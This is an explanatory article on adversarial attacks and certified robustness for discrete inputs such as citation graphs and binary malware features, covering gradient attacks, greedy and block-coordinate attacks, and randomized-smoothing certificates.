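# Adversarial attacks and certified robustness for discrete inputs such as graphs and binary features

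## What do attacks and certificates mean when the input is discrete?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Early research on such attacks dealt mostly with images, where an attacker can shift thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. Many other inputs are discrete, meaning they are built from separate choices that can't be shifted slightly. An email either contains a given word or doesn't, a phone app either asks for camera access or doesn't, and one scientific paper either cites another or doesn't. Research on certified robustness looks for proofs that a model's answer stays the same under every change up to a stated size.

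### Two inputs made of zeros and ones

The simplest discrete input is a binary vector, a list of $d$ entries that are each 0 or 1. A graph can be written as a binary vector by reading off its adjacency matrix row by row. This matrix has one row and one column per node, and holds a 1 wherever two nodes are linked. For example, Cora-ML, a standard test dataset, is a network of scientific papers linked by citations, and the model's task is to sort the papers by subject. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) ignores the direction of citations and keeps only the largest connected piece of the network, which leaves 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. The matrix then has 2,810 × 2,810 entries, or nearly 7.9 million. Each edge fills two of them, so only about 0.2% of the entries in the vector are 1s.

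Each paper in Cora-ML also has a shorter vector, a "bag of words" that records which of 2,879 words occur in its abstract. The average abstract contains about 50 of these words.

The second running example is a malware detector for Android phones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) represented each app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses a particular system call or piece of hardware. They pointed out that an attacker can add or remove such a feature completely but can't change it gradually. The competition benchmark used in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) has 1,461,078 features, though any one app has very few of them.

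### What the attacker may change

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the data before training. In an evasion attack, the attacker usually searches a set of allowed inputs, called the perturbation set, for the one that most increases the model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this formulation for graphs. Without the restriction to allowed inputs, anyone could change a classifier's answer by giving it an entirely different input.

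The natural way to limit changes to binary inputs is to count flips. Each entry either stays the same or changes by exactly 1, so most distances used for images are less informative here. The largest change to any single entry, a common measure for pixels, is 1 whether the attacker flips one entry or a million. The Euclidean distance is just the square root of the number of flips. Fractional changes are meaningless, since an app either requests camera permission or doesn't. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, object more broadly that small image-style changes in security applications can produce feature vectors that never occur in real life. They prefer to give each transformation its own cost, which can be a sum of money. Counting flips is the special case where every change has the same cost.

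Additions and deletions usually deserve separate budgets. More than twenty years ago, spammers could slip past filters by padding a message with "good words" typical of legitimate mail. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains that malware authors also commonly stick to additions, because removing a component could break the malicious behavior. Bojchevski and colleagues define the perturbation set as every vector reachable from the input $x$ by turning at most $r_a$ zeros into ones (additions) and at most $r_d$ ones into zeros (deletions).

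Even small budgets allow a huge number of perturbed inputs. In Cora-ML, an attacker can delete any of 7,981 edges or add any of more than 3.9 million. Adding just two edges can produce almost eight trillion different graphs, which is too many to check one by one.

A count of flips is still a rough model of what a real attacker can do. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues note that a changed feature vector may fool the detector without corresponding to any working app. This is a bigger problem for attacks than for proofs, because an attack on feature vectors might be impossible to carry out, whereas a proof that covers all vectors within the budget also covers those that working apps can produce. However, one edit to an app's code can flip several features at once, so ten edits can exceed a budget of ten flips.

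On graphs, a budget can also limit where the flips fall. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, object to budgets that limit only the total. A budget that seemed modest as a share of all edges allowed 798 changes on Cora-ML, where the average paper has 5.68 links, so an attacker could completely rewire a paper's neighborhood. It's then unclear whether the original label is still correct. They add a local budget for each node. Bojchevski and colleagues use only a global budget, which allows a more powerful attacker and makes robustness harder to guarantee.

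### How one edge affects many predictions

The usual classifier for such data is a graph neural network (GNN), which labels a node using its own features and those of the nodes around it. Each layer combines every node's current vector with those of its neighbors (by averaging, for instance) and passes the result through weights learned in training. After one layer a paper's vector reflects its direct neighbors, and after two it reflects their neighbors as well. The last layer turns each vector into scores for the possible subjects. Edges too far from a node cannot affect its result, so *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids using an attack's budget on them.

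Suppose an attacker adds a single edge between two papers, and the network has two layers that take plain averages. The edge changes the vectors that the first layer computes for the two papers, and the second layer passes those changes on to all of their neighbors. With about six links per paper, one added edge alters the inputs to a dozen or so predictions, and far more if one of the papers is widely cited. An attacker can therefore target a paper without changing its own links or words. With an image classifier, changing one picture doesn't affect the predictions for other pictures.

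### Attacks, failed attacks and certificates

A toy malware detector illustrates what each kind of evidence establishes. The detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above 0. One malicious app scores 3. The attacker can add many features with a weight of −1, but none with a lower weight.

Adding three of these brings the score down to 0, and the app evades the detector. This successful attack proves that the prediction is not robust at $r_a = 3$. A weaker attack might add three features with weights of −0.5, reach a score of 1.5, and fail, but this failure would not show that the detector is robust. With two additions, no choice of features can push the score below 1. This is a certificate for $r_a = 2$ and $r_d = 0$ because it covers every input in the perturbation set.

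A neural network's robustness can't simply be read off its weights. Attackers have to search for the best attack and may miss it, while certificates rely on bounds and may fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness and certificates as typically giving a lower bound. Failing to certify a prediction doesn't show that an attack exists.

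Mujkanovic and colleagues' own experiments are a good reason to distrust failed attacks. They surveyed 49 published defenses for GNNs and picked seven popular ones that covered a range of strategies. Nearly all the earlier tests had used attacks that weren't designed for the defense being tested. When they designed a custom attack for each of the seven, most of the defenses were no better, or only marginally better, than an undefended network. Attacks have continued to improve since then. The evolutionary search in *EvA* lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best previous attack, so some of the robustness measured with the older attack was due to that attack's weakness.

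Certificates don't become outdated in this way, and sometimes one can build them into the model. Herzog and colleagues construct a malware detector whose score can never fall when an app gains features. If it flags an app, adding features can't reverse that decision, even if the attacker knows the model completely. The guarantee doesn't cover deletions. The drawback is that innocent features can't count in an app's favor. Herzog and colleagues cite a drop of about 13% in detection rate for an earlier detector of this kind, though their own design largely avoids the loss.

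Robustness is harder to prove for models without such a convenient structure. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, studied changes to node features and could certify only a few of the nodes in conventionally trained GNNs. They found adversarial examples for many of the others, so a weak proof technique wasn't the only problem. Training the networks for robustness made them up to four times as robust.

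### Adversarial training and smoothed classifiers

The most direct way to train for robustness is adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has changed against the current model. As a formula it is a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the perturbation set around the input $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. The attacker picks the allowed input $\tilde{x}$ with the highest loss, and training finds the weights that minimize this worst-case loss. For a graph, Gosch and colleagues sum the loss over all labeled nodes, because a single changed graph affects them all.

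Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so in practice training alternates with an approximate attack. Each round runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights on the inputs the attack finds. If the attack misses the worst inputs, the model doesn't learn to handle them.

Adversarial training doesn't produce a certificate by itself. One widely used technique that does is randomized smoothing, which *AuditVotes* (2025) describes as the mainstream approach for GNNs. It starts from an ordinary model, the base classifier $f$, and builds a second one out of its votes. One makes many random variations of the input, asks $f$ to classify each of them, and returns the most common answer. The result is the smoothed classifier $g$:

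$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\big(f(\phi(x)) = y\big)$$

The symbol $\phi(x)$ stands for a random variation of $x$, and the formula picks the class $y$ that $f$ is most likely to assign to $\phi(x)$. For binary data, Bojchevski and colleagues use noise with two flip probabilities, $p_+$ (the chance that a 0 becomes a 1) and $p_-$ (the chance that a 1 becomes a 0). One pair of values they use for word features is $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, so each variation of an average Cora-ML abstract loses about 30 of its 50 words and gains about 28 new ones.

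The method works because the noise is this heavy. When the noise already changes dozens of words, an attacker who adds two more can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If the winning class has a large enough majority, it must still win after the attack, and one can calculate how many additions and deletions the majority withstands. The calculation uses only the votes, not the internals of $f$, so it applies to any GNN.

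Randomized smoothing introduces some statistical uncertainty. The exact vote shares can't be computed in practice, so Bojchevski and colleagues estimate them from a million random variations of the input in their graph experiments, and each certificate holds with a probability of 99%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, so someone who deploys the base classifier $f$ has no guarantee.

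### Certified ratio and certified accuracy

Certified ratio and certified accuracy both summarize certificates over a whole test set. The certified ratio is the share of predictions that are provably stable at given radii, whether right or wrong, while the certified accuracy counts only those that are both stable and correct. Suppose the smoothed classifier labels eight of ten papers correctly, and at radii $r_a = 1$ and $r_d = 3$ the certificate covers seven of the ten predictions, five of them correct and two wrong. The certified ratio is then 70% and the certified accuracy is 50%.

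The other three correct predictions are undecided. If an attacker can target each paper separately within these budgets, accuracy under attack is between 50% and 80%. A successful attack on one of the three would lower the upper bound to 70%, and a better proof could raise the lower bound.

The distinction matters because a useless classifier can have a high certified ratio. For example, a classifier that gives every paper the same label has a certified ratio of 100% at any radius. Bojchevski and colleagues report certified ratios for their graph experiments, whereas Gosch and colleagues report certified accuracy, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

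Bojchevski and colleagues observed in 2020 that adding adversarial examples during training also tends to improve certified robustness, and that earlier work had shown this for smoothed classifiers. The benefit depends on a sufficiently powerful attack, but projected gradient descent, the standard attack for continuous data, is poorly suited to discrete data. They had no suitable way to find adversarial examples for a smoothed discrete classifier, so they left adversarial training of such models to future work.

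## Why does projected gradient descent suit discrete inputs poorly?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that changes an input in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. ("Descent" comes from minimization, but an attacker increases the loss.) PGD works very well on images. Binary inputs can't change in small steps, however, so the gradient can point in the wrong direction. How much this matters depends on the model, and there is limited evidence on how often it happens.

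### PGD on an image

Take a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker who may change each value by at most 0.03. The attacker runs the image through the network, then works backward through the layers to get the gradient, which gives the slopes for all pixels at once. Next comes the step. Every pixel moves by a small fixed amount, say 0.01, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative. The last operation is the projection. If a pixel has drifted more than 0.03 from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit, and values below 0 or above 1 return to the valid range. The resulting image is the starting point for the next round. As a formula:

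$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}$ is the projection back into the perturbation set.

The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so PGD relies on small steps. If the loss is smooth, the error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. The attacker also recomputes the gradient after every step, which corrects the direction. Small changes are enough to do damage because they add up across many pixels. If an image has 3,000 pixel values and each change adds 0.001 to the loss, the loss rises by 3 in total.

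### When the only moves are full flips

To run PGD on a graph, an attacker first needs a relaxation, which replaces each 0-or-1 choice with a number $s$ that measures how far a flip has gone, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (flipped). A GNN can process a link of strength 0.3, although no real citation network contains one. The projection keeps every $s$ between 0 and 1 and the sum of the $s$ values within the budget.

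Suppose the loss depends on one possible flip as $L(s) = s - 2s^2$, where $s = 0$ means no flip and $s = 1$ means a full flip. The slope at $s = 0$ is 1, so a step of 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.01, and the actual increase is 0.0098. By the same estimate, a full flip should raise the loss by 1, but $L(1) = -1$, so the flip lowers the loss and helps the model. With the signs reversed, $L(s) = -s + 2s^2$, the slope at 0 is −1, so PGD leaves the entry alone and the attacker misses a flip that would raise the loss by 1.

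Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, trace the error to earlier attacks' assumption that the slope at the start of a flip stays constant throughout. The true effect of a flip is the average slope over the whole flip. In the first example, the slope is $1 - 4s$, which falls from 1 to −3 and averages −1.

The slope itself is also somewhat arbitrary. For an entry $s$ that is always 0 or 1, $s^2$ equals $s$, so $s - 2s^2$ and $-s$ are equal at every valid input, but their slopes at 0 are 1 and −1. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann call gradients on discrete data "undefined" in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018). A relaxed model has slopes only because its formula also accepts fractions.

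Flips can also interfere with each other. Suppose the loss for two possible links is $L(a, b) = a + b - 3ab$. At $a = b = 0$, both slopes are 1, and adding either link alone does raise the loss from 0 to 1. But adding both gives $1 + 1 - 3 = -1$, so an attacker with a budget of two who picks the steepest slopes does worse than one who flips nothing. From the same start, PGD increases $a$ and $b$ together and stalls when both are about 1/3, where both slopes vanish and the loss is only 1/3.

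Recomputing the gradient after each flip helps. Once $a = 1$, the slope for $b$ is −2, so the attacker knows to stop. But this fails on the reversed function, $-a - b + 3ab$, where flipping both raises the loss by 1 but flipping either one alone lowers it by 1. An attacker who accepts only flips that raise the loss would never make the first one.

Gradients mispredict the effect of flips when the loss curves within a single flip or when flips interact, and both happen in a GNN. Neither happens in the toy malware detector described earlier, even though its inputs are binary. The detector just adds up the weights of an app's features, so the gradient is the list of weights, and adding the features with the most negative weights is the best possible attack.

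### Why a GNN's loss curves

The curvature comes partly from the way GNNs account for a node's degree, its number of links. A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the standard types, counts every node as its own neighbor, so a paper with six links has degree 7. Each layer multiplies what node $u$ passes to node $v$ by

$$\frac{a_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u\,d_v}}$$

where $a_{uv}$ is the strength of the link and $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two degrees. A new link appears in the top of this fraction and also in the bottom, and it changes the bottom for all the other links of both papers.

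For example, let each paper carry a single number, its evidence for some wrong subject, so that the loss on a paper rises with its number. A new paper has the value 1 and no links yet. An attacker considers linking it to a paper with the value 2.4 and degree 7. With a link of strength $s$, one GCN layer gives the new paper the value

$$h(s) = \frac{1}{1+s} + \frac{2.4\,s}{\sqrt{(1+s)(7+s)}}$$

Without the link, this value is 1. The slope at $s = 0$ is $-1 + 2.4/\sqrt{7}$, or about −0.09, so PGD would leave the link out. With the full link, the value is $0.5 + 2.4/4 = 1.1$, so adding it would have helped the attacker. The link brings in evidence from the neighbor but also dilutes the paper's own evidence, and the dilution is steepest at $s = 0$. The distortion is smaller for a paper with hundreds of links, since one more hardly changes its degree, but most papers in Cora-ML have only a few.

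Stacking layers makes flips interact. In a two-layer GCN, paper $u$ can influence paper $v$ through a paper $m$ between them, and the strength of that influence contains the product $a_{um}\,a_{mv}$. If neither link exists, the product's slope is zero with respect to each, although adding both would open a new path. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) similarly criticizes GradArgmax, an attack that picks flips by their gradients, for ignoring their "long-term" benefit and for running into zero gradients in some situations.

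Even a drastically simplified GNN keeps these properties. Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear operation between the two layers of a GCN, which reduces its scores to $\hat{A}^2XW$. Here $\hat{A}$ is the degree-normalized adjacency matrix, $X$ holds the papers' words and $W$ holds the learned weights. The scores are still nonlinear in the links, because $\hat{A}$ is squared and depends on the degrees, but they are linear in the words. For a fixed rival subject, each word therefore contributes separately, and the gradient gives the exact effect of changing it. Zügner and colleagues used gradients to choose which words to flip for this reason, although they had argued against gradients in the same paper.

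### How often the gradient misleads

Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in a two-layer GCN trained on Cora-ML. For each paper in the dataset, they sampled pairs of possible edge flips that share that paper and compared the gradient with the change in loss when they actually made the flips. In some cases, the loss moved in the opposite direction to the one the gradient indicated. In others, two flips each moved the loss one way when made separately and the opposite way when made together. They found several cases of both for every paper, and the result held under two different loss functions.

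That is good evidence that the errors are widespread, but the preprint gives no percentages, so several misleading pairs per paper could be a large share of the sample or a tiny one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose flips with a paper in common because these are more likely to affect each other, so the results can't be extended to two flips far apart in the graph. The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy an attacker loses by relying on the gradient.

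Some of the gradient's unreliability is unrelated to discreteness. An attacker who can't see the target model usually trains a stand-in and uses its gradients, which vary with the stand-in's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a stand-in 500 times from different starting weights and recorded the gradient on two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.007 and 0.004, and attacking the edge with the higher average did more damage. Individual runs varied enough that a single stand-in could rank the two edges in the wrong order. They studied poisoning attacks, but evasion attacks that rely on a stand-in are subject to the same noise.

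### From fractions back to zeros and ones

PGD on a relaxed graph ends with fractional link flips, and the attacker must then decide which flips to make, either by rounding each fraction or by treating it as the probability of making that flip. Suppose the loss for one possible flip is $L(s) = s - 2s^2$, where $s = 0$ leaves the link unchanged and $s = 1$ flips it. PGD reaches $s = 0.25$, where the loss is 0.125. Rounding returns the original input, with a loss of 0. Sampling makes the flip a quarter of the time, and the loss is then −1.

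Sampling works much better when the difficulty comes only from interactions between flips. In the two-link example, PGD stalls near $a = b = 1/3$. Independent draws from these probabilities add exactly one link 4/9 of the time, for a loss of 1, and both links 1/9 of the time, for a loss of −1. The average loss is 1/3, equal to the relaxed loss. An attacker who draws several times and keeps the best result will soon find the optimal attack, so rounding is a serious obstacle mainly where the loss curves as a single flip variable moves from 0 to 1.

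### Spending the budget on the wrong nodes

An attacker who wants to lower a GNN's accuracy can't follow the gradient of accuracy, because accuracy stays constant until a prediction changes and then jumps. PGD needs a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

Suppose one flip lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.1 to 0.01 for a paper the model already misclassifies, and another lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 for a paper the model classifies correctly. If there are two classes, the second flip changes the model's answer. But cross-entropy rises by 2.3 for the first flip and by 0.4 for the second, so an attacker guided by it chooses the flip that affects the already misclassified paper. Image attacks mostly avoid this problem because each image has its own budget, whereas an attack on a whole graph shares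 one budget among all the nodes.

An attack guided by cross-entropy can waste much of its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared objectives in an evolutionary search, which uses no gradients, to isolate the effect of the objective. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the search guided by cross-entropy left the GNN's accuracy at about 79%, while the search guided by accuracy itself lowered it to 54%. Losses that level off once a node is misclassified avoid much of this waste. PRBCD, the strongest gradient attack in their comparison, already uses such a loss but still did clearly worse than their final search, so the choice of loss can't fully explain the gap.

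### Memory

Most entries of an adjacency matrix are 0, so storing only the 1s saves space. The gradient can't be stored this way, because it has a value for every absent link too. PubMed, another citation network that Bojchevski and colleagues use, has 19,717 papers and 44,324 links, but its full gradient has almost 389 million entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 1.6 gigabytes per copy. The gradient for a graph with a million nodes would take up four terabytes.

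PRBCD avoids this by working on one random block of possible links at a time. That makes large graphs manageable, but memory doesn't seem to limit how well the attack works. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased the block size from 500 links to 4 million, and separately gave the attack more steps, it did not noticeably improve. Their own search did improve with more computing power. These results fit their view that PRBCD gets stuck in solutions that no small change improves.

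### Staying within the valid inputs

Projection is easy for images because each pixel has its own limits. A budget on the number of flips is also manageable, but rules that keep a changed input realistic can be much harder to enforce.

Zügner and colleagues wanted changes that a person looking at the graph wouldn't notice, so they limit which words an attacker can add to a paper. They imagine picking one of the paper's existing words at random, then moving to a random word that has appeared with it in some paper. The attacker may add a new word only if this procedure is likely enough to reach it. Without the rule, their attack often inserted words unlikely for a paper's subject, such as "david" in neural-network papers and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models. The attacker may always delete words, since deletions create no new combinations. PGD can handle this rule because the attacker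 can work out the forbidden words in advance and keep them fixed.

Zügner and colleagues' rule for links is harder to work with. They apply a statistical test to the number of links per node and accept a changed graph only if the distribution still looks like the original. Whether one new link is acceptable depends on all the other changes, so the attacker can't list the acceptable links in advance, and there's no simple formula for the nearest acceptable graph. Instead, they check each candidate flip before making it.

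### Defenses that only hide the gradient

A defense can stop PGD without making the model more robust. Suppose a defender rounds every link strength to 0 or 1 before the GNN processes the graph. Rounding doesn't change real graphs, so the model gives the same answers as before and the same adversarial graphs still fool it. But its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Akhondzadeh and colleagues list this false sense of security among the drawbacks of gradient attacks.

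Image models have the same weakness in principle, but with discrete inputs the defender can use the trick without losing accuracy on real data, because the fractions that PGD relies on never occur there.

### What the original paper claimed

In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues wrote that PGD is "not well suited for discrete data", citing only the 2018 paper by Zügner and colleagues. That paper makes a broader claim with less direct support. Its introduction describes gradient-based approaches as "not suited" to discrete graphs and features, but elsewhere it calls them "suboptimal" or "not optimal for discrete data". Slides from a talk by Zügner and colleagues describe gradient information as "less reliable", which is probably the most accurate wording.

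The gradient attack they tested was the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), not PGD. In its original form, FGSM takes a single step. They compared it with their own method, Nettack, which calculates the exact effect of each link flip on the simplified GCN. A third attack added links between the target and random nodes of other classes. Each attack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. The table shows the share of targeted nodes that a GCN still classified correctly on two citation networks and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs.

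| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| FGSM | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

FGSM fooled the GCN almost every time on the citation networks. The evidence that it suits discrete inputs poorly comes from PolBlogs, where it did slightly worse than adding links at random. All these results come from poisoning tests, in which Zügner and colleagues retrained the network on the changed graph, so they provide little direct evidence about evasion.

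The paper also plots the gradient against the actual change in loss for individual links. In some plots, even their signs differ. Like the later experiment on Cora-ML, these examples show that the error occurs, but not how often.

### Gradients still rank single flips usefully

The same research group soon used gradients for links as well. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) treats the graph as something to optimize and takes gradients through the whole training process. The attack makes one flip, recomputes the gradient and repeats, so it uses the gradient only to rank the possible next flips. Small changes chosen this way consistently caused a strong drop in a GCN's performance. Despite their criticism, Liu and colleagues also use the ordinary gradient to shortlist edges before examining each one more carefully. A ranking can be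 useful even when the gradient is wrong about the size of each effect, as long as some of the best flips rank near the top.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared PRBCD with their evolutionary search in attacks on one node at a time. PRBCD did better when only one flip was allowed, but the search did better from two flips upward. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the search failed on 2. If inaccurate gradients for individual flips were the main problem, PRBCD should have struggled even with a single flip. The result suggests that interactions between flips are a bigger problem, since a larger budget allows more of these interactions.

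## Which attacks work on graphs and binary features?

Checking every combination of flips is infeasible, so practical attacks search only part of the perturbation set. Some repeatedly make the best single flip, others run PGD on a continuous relaxation of the graph, and a recent one uses an evolutionary algorithm to search over whole sets of flips without gradients. All results below are for models without randomized smoothing.

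### Making one flip at a time

Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues compared with FGSM, is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step without looking further ahead. It targets a single node. The attacker first trains a stand-in model, the simplified GCN whose scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$. If the target paper $v$ currently belongs to subject $c_{\text{old}}$, each possible flip receives the score

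$$s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat{A}'^2 X' W\big]_{v,c} - \big[\hat{A}'^2 X' W\big]_{v,c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\hat{A}'$ and $X'$ describe the links and words after the flip. This is the lead that the strongest rival subject would have, so a positive score means that the stand-in gives a wrong answer. The attacker scores every allowed flip, makes the one with the highest score, and starts again from the changed graph until the budget runs out.

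If the attacker edits only the target paper in Cora-ML, each round compares up to 2,809 links and 2,879 words. Recomputing $\hat{A}^2$ from scratch for every link would be slow, so Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry in constant time. This works because one flip changes only a few terms in each entry, and only nodes within two steps of the target matter. In their tests, an attacker who could edit both links and words needed about three changes on average to fool the stand-in model. Changing links did more damage than changing words.

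The attacker can also edit other papers instead of the target. Zügner and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker edit five randomly chosen neighbors of each target. After retraining on the changed graph, a GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly, compared with 1% when the attacker edited the target itself.

Some greedy attacks need less computation because they use gradients to rank the flips. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defenses, includes FGA, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every link and flips the link with the largest value. The library also offers an attack based on integrated gradients, which average the gradient over the whole flip instead of using only its value at the start. This corrects for curvature within a single flip. However, all these attacks, including Nettack with its exact scores, score flips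 one at a time, so they don't account for pairs of flips that only work together.

### PGD on a relaxed graph

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGD to graphs by treating the relaxed entries as probabilities. Each pair of nodes $i$ gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping the link between them. During the attack, an absent link has strength $s_i$ and an existing one has strength $1 - s_i$. The attacker repeatedly moves all these numbers along the gradient and projects them back into the budget $\Delta$. If $a_i$ is the value after the gradient step, the projection is

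$$s_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ a_i - \mu)\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is 0 if the resulting values already add up to at most $\Delta$. Otherwise, the attacker chooses the $\mu$ that makes them add up to exactly $\Delta$. The sum falls as $\mu$ rises, so the attacker can find this value quickly by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

If the budget is one flip and a gradient step gives three possible links values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, their sum of 1.7 exceeds the budget. The projection subtracts $\mu = 0.25$ from each value and replaces the negative result with 0. This leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1, and removes the weakest candidate.

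At the end, the attacker draws several random graphs from the probabilities, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, about 23% of draws contain both remaining links and so exceed the budget. Xu and colleagues reported that their attack outperformed the best existing attacks at the same budget, a year after Zügner and colleagues had argued that gradients were poorly suited to graphs.

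### Updating a random block of links

PRBCD, or projected randomized block coordinate descent (also written PR-BCD), is the memory-saving version of this attack. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) bases it on the observation that the final attack contains only a few flips, so almost all the flip probabilities in a full relaxed graph end up as 0. The paper estimates that attacking PubMed through its full matrix takes around 20 gigabytes of memory.

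The attacker picks a random block of $b$ possible links and gives each a flip probability, starting from 0. One round updates the list $p$ of these probabilities as follows:

$$p^{(t)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\Big(p^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t\,\nabla_{p}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A \oplus p^{(t-1)}, X),\, y\big)\Big)$$

$A \oplus p$ is the adjacency matrix $A$ with each probability added to an absent link or subtracted from an existing one. The step size is $\alpha_t$, and $\Pi_{\Delta}$ is the same projection as before, which keeps the expected number of flips within the budget. Pairs outside the block remain unchanged and take up no memory.

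After the projection, many probabilities in the block are 0. The attacker replaces those links with new random ones and keeps the rest, which lets it search more of the graph without losing promising flips. If more than half of the block is still above 0, the attacker drops the links with the lowest values until half of the block is free. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops replacing links and fine-tunes the remaining probabilities with shrinking steps. It then samples the final flips from these probabilities. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on PRBCD, describes drawing several graphs and returning the one that does the most damage.

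A block can be a small share of the possible links. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used blocks of 500,000 links in their comparison, which is about 13% of the possible links in Cora-ML and less than 0.3% of those in PubMed.

Geisler and colleagues compared several gradient attacks on a GCN trained on Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the links. PGD on the full adjacency matrix lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%. PRBCD, which works on blocks of the matrix, lowered it to 64.5%, so working on blocks did not weaken the attack. The strongest attack was a simple greedy version that flips the links with the largest gradients in each block, which lowered accuracy to 62.2%.

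The memory savings allowed attacks on much larger graphs. In a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links lowered a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores links. Geisler and colleagues also attacked individual nodes in graphs of up to 111 million nodes.

They also compared PRBCD with Nettack on single nodes in Cora-ML, without retraining the models. PRBCD was slightly stronger on every architecture and at every budget they tried. Nettack calculates the exact effect of each change, but on a simplified model, whereas PRBCD uses approximate gradients of the model it is attacking. Approximating the gradients hurt the attack less than simplifying the model did, which weakens the 2018 argument against gradients.

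An attacker with access to the real model can also adapt to its defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Cosine-GCN, a defended network, on a graph of about 169,000 nodes. The network was fairly robust to an attack designed for a different model. When they ran PRBCD directly on it, Cosine-GCN did slightly worse than an ordinary GCN.

### A loss that stops at the right point

PRBCD is also effective partly because of its loss function. With cross-entropy, an attack wastes budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies, so Geisler and colleagues first tried masked cross-entropy, which leaves those nodes out. This doubled the drop in accuracy in a greedy attack on PubMed but hardly helped in PGD.

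PGD may have been reversing its own successful attacks. Once the model misclassifies a node, masked cross-entropy no longer rewards the flips that caused the error. Other flips continue to gain probability, and when the total exceeds the budget, the projection lowers every probability. The flips that caused the error lose probability until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. A greedy attack avoids this because its flips are permanent.

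Their solution is the tanh margin:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

$z_y$ is the model's score for the correct class, and the maximum is the highest score among the wrong ones. The result is close to −1 for a node that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 for one it gets badly wrong. The curve is steepest at 0, where the prediction changes, so the attacker concentrates on nodes near this boundary. The slope is still positive just past 0, so the attack pushes each node some way beyond the boundary, and small reductions by the projection no longer bring it back.

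### A limit for every node

Gosch and colleagues added their local budgets to PRBCD in an extension called LRBCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent). The 798 changes they cited for a 5% budget on Cora-ML seem to count each link in both directions, since 5% of the dataset's 7,981 links is 399. Even 399 is 70 times the number of links the average paper in the dataset has, and most have fewer than three.

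Gosch and colleagues measured that attacks limited only by a total budget do rewire whole neighborhoods in practice. In attacks with PRBCD, many of the papers that the GCN came to misclassify had more links changed than they originally had. Gosch and colleagues cite their earlier work with artificial graphs, where changes on this scale usually altered the correct label, in which case a changed prediction doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

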